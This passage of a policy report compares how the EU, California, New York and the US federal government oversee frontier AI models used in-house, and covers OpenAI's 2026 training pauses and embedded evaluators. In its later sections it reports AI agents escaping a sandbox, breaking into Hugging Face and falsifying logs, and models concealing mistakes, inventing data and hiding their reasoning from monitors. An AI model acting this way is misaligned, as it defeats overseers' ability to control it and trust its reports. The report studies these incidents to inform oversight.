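If the same company were in Toronto, with no staff, customers or users of its output in the EU, it would have no obligations to the Commission. If it then opened an office in Dublin and let the engineers there use the agent, it would have a system in use in the Union and would be in roughly the same position as the Lyon company.

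It could instead keep the agent in Toronto and send only the finished code to Dublin. Article 2(1) would still cover the agent, because people in the Union use its output. But that provision applies to systems, and under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market only when the provider makes the surrounding system available or puts it into service. The Commission could therefore have authority over the agent but no clear right to a report on the model.

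Selling the payment service to European customers would strengthen that claim, since the model would be essential to a service offered in the Union, but Pistillo finds it unclear how courts will interpret "on the Union market". Slaughter and May quote Commission guidance on transparency that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in Europe should not be enough by itself to trigger the output rule, but deliberate sales to Europeans do not fit that description.

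The Toronto company can therefore avoid most of the Act by keeping both the agent and its code out of Europe, although this would not make the model any less capable, or any less dangerous if stolen.

### The five questions

1. Who is covered? The Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations. It probably also covers companies that build AI systems for their own use in the Union. Whether the model inside such a system is covered depends largely on whether a product or service for others relies on it.

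2. When does the duty start? For a model that the company intends to launch, it can start during training, with the notification. For one that stays in-house, the strongest argument puts the start at the first day of real use.

3. What reaches the regulator? For a launched model, a signatory sends its Framework, a detailed Model Report with test results and samples, and updates. For an in-house model, the AI Office may receive only the Framework and any incident reports.

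4. Can the regulator check this independently? Since August 2026, the Commission can demand access to a provider's model and test it. It depends on the company's records for earlier versions, and it cannot test a model it does not know about.

5. What happens if the model is never launched? If the company needs the model to serve its customers, or if its use affects people's rights in the Union, the Commission can treat it as placed on the market and demand the same information as for a public model. Otherwise the company has a good argument that it owes no report on the model at all.

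## California and New York: reports to the state on in-house use

California and New York require the largest AI developers to plan for the catastrophic risks of using their own models in-house, and to send confidential summaries of their risk assessments to a state office. The EU left open whether developers have such duties for in-house use. Neither state requires a licence. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act starts on 1 January 2027, so the practical experience so far comes from California. Illinois has enacted similar legislation, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

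### Who has to report

Older descriptions of the RAISE Act are unreliable because an amendment replaced its whole text. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

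The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same two thresholds.

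Only large developers have to plan for risk from in-house use and send summaries to the state. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents, publish basic facts about a model when they release it, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But both laws reserve their main civil penalties for large developers, even for breaches of these duties.

The revenue threshold therefore exempts laboratories that sell little or nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without having to send either state a summary, as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million.

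Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

### What the state receives

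A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

Under SB 53, a company largely decides what to commit to in its framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. The company must follow its own framework, but having a weak one doesn't break the law.

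Neither law defines "extensively", so one company might review a model before 50 engineers try it on real code, while another might wait until 5,000 depend on it. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services could define the term, because the Act allows it to adopt rules.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays in-house needs no such report. For in-house models, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Because of the word "any", a company that made no assessment during a quarter may have nothing to summarise, unless it committed in its framework to making one.

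Companies submit the summaries through a confidential portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). An earlier version of SB 53 would have made in-house assessments public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

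| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration of developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| In-house summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
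| Incidents posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes, for some safety staff | None in the Act |

New York's disclosure statement is the closest thing either state has to a licence. From January, no large developer may develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. But the office does not have to approve the statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement must identify the company, its New York offices, its main owners and three contacts. It need not list the company's models, but the office can ask for more information, and a list of in-house systems would be an obvious thing to request.

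The Act applies only to models developed, released or operated at least partly in New York. A company that kept a model entirely in California would not have to tell New York about it.

### A January assessment in a March report

Kwon and Casper's example of a January assessment followed by daily changes shows how much a summary can miss. Suppose the system is an in-house coding agent at a large developer in San Francisco, which found the risk low in January. If each of 28 daily changes in February lengthened the tasks that the agent could complete by 2 per cent, the total increase would be

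1.02^28 − 1 ≈ 0.74,

or 74 per cent.

At the end of March, the company sends California a summary of its only assessment, from January, and everything in the summary may be true. The company's framework determines whether it should have reassessed the agent, and might require a new assessment only after a "substantial" change. The state does not receive the test data, so it cannot check for signs that the January results are out of date.

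The company could also have chosen to report every six months, in which case its summary might not arrive until July. New York's version of the rule is stronger because the state's office could refuse such a schedule.

Even quarterly reports can be too slow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in-house from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. A company that reported in mid-February and mid-May could use a model in-house for that long and announce it before mentioning it to the state.

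### Penalties and employees

Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it should also cover the confidential summaries. If the San Francisco company knew in March that its agent had become much more dangerous, it could be breaking the law by calling the risk low on the basis of the January tests.

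But the ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could plead ignorance more convincingly if it had not retested its agent, so the exception gives it a reason not to retest. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

Employees may know what a company's summary leaves out. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer's account of the February changes would give the state evidence besides the company's own summary, and could give it grounds to demand the records.

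This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who builds tools for the agent may see every change and still fall outside SB 53's protection, though general employment law may help. Because the summaries are confidential, the people who know the system best may also never see what the company told the state about it.

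### California's first year

The first public complaint under SB 53, made in February 2026, concerned a released model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that its own framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had not found this ability in its tests. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

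The Midas Project could make its case because both the framework and OpenAI's safety report on the model were public. For an in-house model, outsiders would have only the framework.

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in-house escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

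A critical safety incident under the law is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

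KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the high threshold for harm and an exclusion for safety evaluations. The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests, since it covers only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. The incident therefore arguably belonged in the fourth category, but the state office did not treat it as reportable. New York uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

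At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. By August, two quarterly deadlines had passed for companies on the default schedule. Companies may have sent every summary on time, but the filings are confidential, so no public record would show it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality unless the emergency office analyses them and shares what it learns.

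Enforcement has so far gone through the attorney general, who opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can produce the logs and test results that a summary omits. But the state did not need SB 53 to discover this incident, because Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and OpenAI then disclosed its part in it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no outside victim would have existed to report the incident.

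*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends the law's basic design, in which companies disclose their practices and government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

In November, California's governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills, neither of which is law, that Mowshowitz (2026) describes and endorses in *RTFB*. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would go further and regulate in-house use directly, by requiring companies to wait before using new models for AI research.

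### A template for better summaries

In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney and colleagues propose a voluntary standard form for reports on in-house risk. The form covers much more than either state requires.

The template covers two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who steals, sabotages or misuses a model. For each threat, the company presents evidence about means (whether the model or person could cause serious harm), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would stop them). This evidence forms a safety case, a structured argument that the in-house use is acceptably safe. The company must also present the strongest counterarguments.

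To decide when to report, a company would first ask whether an in-house system is riskier than anything it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, the company would check whether its last safety case still holds. If the risk has grown, it would send an update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months.

These rules would help in the February example, because many small changes can together invalidate a safety case. If the company noticed in mid-February that the January case no longer held, the state would find out by early March. But the company would still have to notice the problem, and it would be judging its own safety case.

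The template's indicators differ in how far an outsider could check them.

| Indicator | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Scores on tests of programming and AI research | Access to the same version of the model |
| Behaviour in "honeypot" tests, which offer the model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave | Access to the model, and some confidence that it does not recognise the test |
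| Share of AI-written code that goes into use without human review | The company's code and review logs |
| Share of known bad actions that the monitoring system catches | Permission to test the monitoring system |
| Number of people who can use versions without safety filters | Access records, or an employee willing to contradict the figure |
| Spending on AI for research, compared with researchers' salaries | The company's accounts; the state already collects wage data |

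The first two indicators concern the model, so independent testers could repeat the measurements if the company gave them access. Most of the others concern how the company works, and the evidence for them is in the company's own records.

Unverified reports can still contain damaging admissions. The template includes a question about whether training has made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged it was unsure how much one of these incidents had affected Mythos Preview. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have struggled to discover the incident. A less candid company could leave such an incident out of its report, and a state office with only the summary would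 probably not notice.

### The five questions

1. Who is covered? Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and report on in-house risk. New York's Act also requires a connection with the state.

2. When does the duty start? A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Its framework then determines when it assesses in-house risk, and the summaries follow every three months or on another schedule.

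3. What reaches the regulator? It receives a confidential summary of the company's own assessments, along with reports of the most serious incidents. New York will also get a register of large developers. Neither law requires companies to submit the underlying test data or the model.

4. Can the regulator check this independently? Neither law gives the office that receives the summaries a power to test models or inspect laboratories. In California, the attorney general can subpoena records, and some employees can report violations with legal protection, but both usually depend on someone first suspecting a problem.

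5. What happens if the model is never launched? A large developer must still follow its framework and send summaries of its in-house risk assessments, which neither China's filing rules nor, in many cases, the EU's AI Act would require. A laboratory below the revenue threshold owes the state only incident reports.

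## The United States federal government: control over release and plans to look earlier

California and New York require large developers to report on in-house use. No federal law requires this, or requires approval before a company releases a model. In June 2026, however, an order from the Trump administration led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users, and a request from the administration led OpenAI to delay a full launch.

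### Six weeks before the announcement

Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in-house from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April, according to the IAPS guide to risk reporting. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

During those six weeks, the public could not test the model, and no federal law required Anthropic to tell officials that it existed. Anything officials knew about it before April came from voluntary disclosure. The government formally responded on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, when President Trump signed an executive order.

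### The June order

Much of the order concerns defending government computers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI.

The part that matters for testing is section 3 of the order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can:

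- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help to choose the partners who get early access.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If the framework had already existed and Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to its first partners on 7 April, a 30-day period would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after the model became available in-house. A 90-day period would have begun on 7 January, before anyone at Anthropic could use that version. If a company used a model in-house for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, government testers with a 30-day period would see it only in the last month.

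The framework allows developers to ask the government about models still under development, but doesn't require them to. The benchmark measures only hacking, so the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic then needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

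The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Reuters obtained a copy, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays its account that the stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. According to public reporting cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers knew how to get around the models' safeguards. The government therefore seems to have acted on a tip about models already in use, rather than on its own pre-launch test.

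On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports.

The letter also restricted in-house use. Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence even if they worked in the United States, until the exemption of 26 June covered their use of Mythos 5. But this restriction depended on nationality, so an American engineer could use the same model for the same work, with the same safeguards, without a licence.

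The legal basis is uncertain. According to Mayer Brown, the letter makes two novel claims: that an AI model is itself a controlled technology, and that giving someone remote access to it is an export. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

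Export law, read broadly, might also require companies to get licences for foreign employees who build or maintain AI infrastructure, which could affect who may take part in training. But as with the Chinese proposals on exports, an official could grant a licence without learning how the developer had trained or tested the model.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

On the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and the government had asked for the limited launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

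The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, says that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen the government impose export controls on a competitor. The think tank argues that those controls are an implicit threat to every company that later receives a request.

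The think tank worries mainly that this power lacks legal limits. An administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or delay a company's release while approving a competitor's. Yet it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

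The administration says the programme is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The June letter relied on export law and a fear of foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown thinks that fear has some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. The firm also suggests a narrower reading of the letter, that the department may have wanted only to contain those abilities, not to claim authority over AI models in general. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, which fits that reading. OpenAI called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

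The letter imposed an ordinary licence requirement on Anthropic, though it applied only to foreigners' access and arrived after the models were in use. OpenAI received only a request, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. The Center for American Progress is probably right that few companies would want to find out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also treats approval as the existing practice, describing a bill that would require it before release as formalising the administration's current approach.

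The practice resembles China's filing procedure in that officials in both countries can hold up a launch without a clear legal power to license models. But Chinese companies can read the standard their models have to meet, including the pass marks, while the American framework is secret.

### What government testers received

The order provides for access to models but does not specify whether testers receive the weights or only an account for sending prompts. It also does not mention training data, training logs, records of in-house use or the developer's own test results.

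The framework may add some of these. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not release it. In a 9 September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to make it public. Several senators have also asked for information. There seems to be no public account of what officials received when they examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's statement covers only its plans and the models' capabilities. None of this is evidence that testers saw anything about training.

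They may still have learned a lot about the models' abilities. A company cannot easily train a model to pass a classified test whose questions it has never seen, whereas Chinese companies write many of their own test questions. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers, which would weaken this advantage if they shared the questions too. It is sensible to keep the questions secret, but harder to justify keeping the framework secret, because outsiders cannot tell what a successful test means or whether officials treat all companies alike.

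As with the European Commission's evaluations, even a good test in March would not have shown what Mythos Preview had done in-house since February.

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained or planned to train models with more than 10^26 operations. The reports were to cover the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order did not provide for verifying the reports, but officials would have learned about a large model while its developer was still training it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

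### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI; the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

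1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
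4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The first layer includes training, so it applies earlier in development than the June order. It starts this early because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test got into outside systems, and a check at launch comes too late to prevent that.

However, the auditor reports to the board committee rather than the government, and published accounts do not mention a right for officials to see the findings. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".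 It mentions that laws may eventually follow. Companies can act on a voluntary agreement at once, but the government cannot punish a company that fails to.

The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out those that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

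The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies also set these standards internally, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its standard even if that standard is weak.

The auditors' job is unclear. Under the Accord, they assess whether the controls work, but the White House's December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from Reuters, refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that a company's alarm system works without testing the model, but monitoring the model's safety would require continuing access to it.

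Published accounts also leave open whether auditors can see training logs and unreleased models, whether they may publish what they find, and how the companies must protect the auditors' independence. Anthropic and OpenAI already host outside evaluators, but it is unclear whether those would count. Until the companies settle these points, appointing an auditor is weak evidence that anyone has checked their conduct before launch.

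### Four bills in Congress

Four bills would give the federal government firmer powers, but they differ in when its oversight would begin. None is law, and supporters will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| Bill | When oversight would begin | Who would test |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | On request, but with penalties only for release | Department of Energy |
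| FRONTIER Act | Through continuing assessments, in the version of July 2026 | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Before release, which would need approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Before in-house use as well as before release | Government evaluators inside the company |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, so officials could examine the developer's work much more closely than the June order allows. But the penalty of at least $1 million a day would apply only to a company that released a model without complying, so a company that kept its model in-house could refuse the request without being fined.

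The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the first version, which included independent audits, incident reports and national standards to avoid rules that differ by state. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but without binding standards, developers would find it harder to predict which ones officials would consider dangerous.

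Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the four built around a full licence. A company would need approval only to release a model, so it could use one in-house for six months before needing approval to sell it, or indefinitely if it never released it. The quality of the licence would depend on the verification organisations and, as with other auditors, on who chose and paid them.

The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test the same model before the six months began. Evaluators inside the company might also notice a system that nobody had declared to the government. That would help with the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe.

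Under the draft, models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources used to develop them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But to enforce a limit on resources, CAISI would need reliable evidence about training as well as a model to test.

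The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, less than ten months passed between Mythos Preview first becoming available in-house and the December agreement on auditors. The emergency powers would go to the official who used export controls against Anthropic in June, so the Center for American Progress's concerns about secrecy and favouritism would apply here too unless the final text guarded against both.

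### The five questions

1. Who is covered? The June framework covers developers who volunteer models that the NSA considers capable enough at hacking. The Accord covers six companies. Microsoft, which also develops advanced models, is not one of them.

2. When does the duty start? There is no general duty. Under the framework, the government can get access up to 30 days before a company's trusted partners do. The Accord's controls apply during training, but only as a voluntary commitment.

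3. What reaches the regulator? Participating developers give the government access to a model, in a form the order does not specify. Reports under the Accord go to the company's own board.

4. Can the regulator check this independently? Officials can test a model's hacking abilities with their own classified benchmark, which is real verification. No published rule gives them a right to training records or to earlier versions of the model.

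5. What happens if the model is never launched? The framework's 30 days count back from a planned release, so a model that stays in-house may never reach government testers. The six signatories have promised to monitor such models themselves. Of the four bills, only the SAFE AI Act clearly calls for a test before a company's own staff start using a model.

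## Evaluators inside AI companies and the OpenAI pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and again from 20 September to 1 October. No authority ordered either pause. Most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from OpenAI, and some of the rest comes from private evaluators it allowed to examine its systems.

### Two pauses in training

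OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Before the break-in, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which models could use tools.

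On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

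OpenAI made both decisions itself. Under its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. If a model reaches the Critical level, the policy requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The policy therefore applies earlier than a licensing rule for public services, but OpenAI can rewrite it.

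OpenAI described its new safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞 summarises in detail. A model now goes through three stages (research, in-house use and release) and must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next. During research it trains without an internet connection, and software stops the job if it detects that the model has got online. Staff can also halt research jobs from a central system, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. People still have to decide to give that order, and on 20 September that decision may have taken much of the two and a half hours.

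During the in-house stage, employees use the model for real work, and it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be mandatory before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would give regulators a dated document to inspect, if they had authority over training.

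### What a launch regulator would have known

If OpenAI had answered to a regulator with the powers of China's CAC, officials could have tested ChatGPT on 19 September and again on 21 September without noticing a difference, because the pause affected only internal work. They would have learned of the pause from OpenAI's public post on 25 September.

They would have known even less about the system behind the July break-in. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the company would have had no reason to file it.

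Officials would have noticed a delayed launch more easily. On 28 September, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If OpenAI had already applied to launch it, officials would have seen the application stall, but they would have needed the company to explain why.

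Some of the missing information concerned a model already in use. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that summer. A regulator could have approved the launch without knowing about this behaviour, unless OpenAI had disclosed it privately. The company now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations can take longer.

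Officials could not have solved the problem by copying OpenAI's own pre-deployment tests, because the best evidence about one model, trained for long tasks, came from in-house use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a few employees used the model and saw failures that those tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what the employees had seen.

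### Models that may stay in-house

Companies may keep more of their strongest models in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. They describe models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies have struggled to control in tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff also disagree about whether to reserve future models for internal use.

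The sources are anonymous, which makes it hard to judge how common these views are. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic had delayed the first round of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and said it might slow down or hold back again.

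If companies did reserve these models for in-house use, someone inside the company would have to check them.

### The evaluators now inside

Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced their "employee-like access" on 15 October. The company argues that outsiders need this access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, such as training details. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower publishing rights.

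OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). It described the agreements in a post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessment, including safety practices and training | Agreed separately with each organisation |
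| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's influence on the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Who can end the access | Anthropic, since no law requires it | OpenAI, for the same reason |

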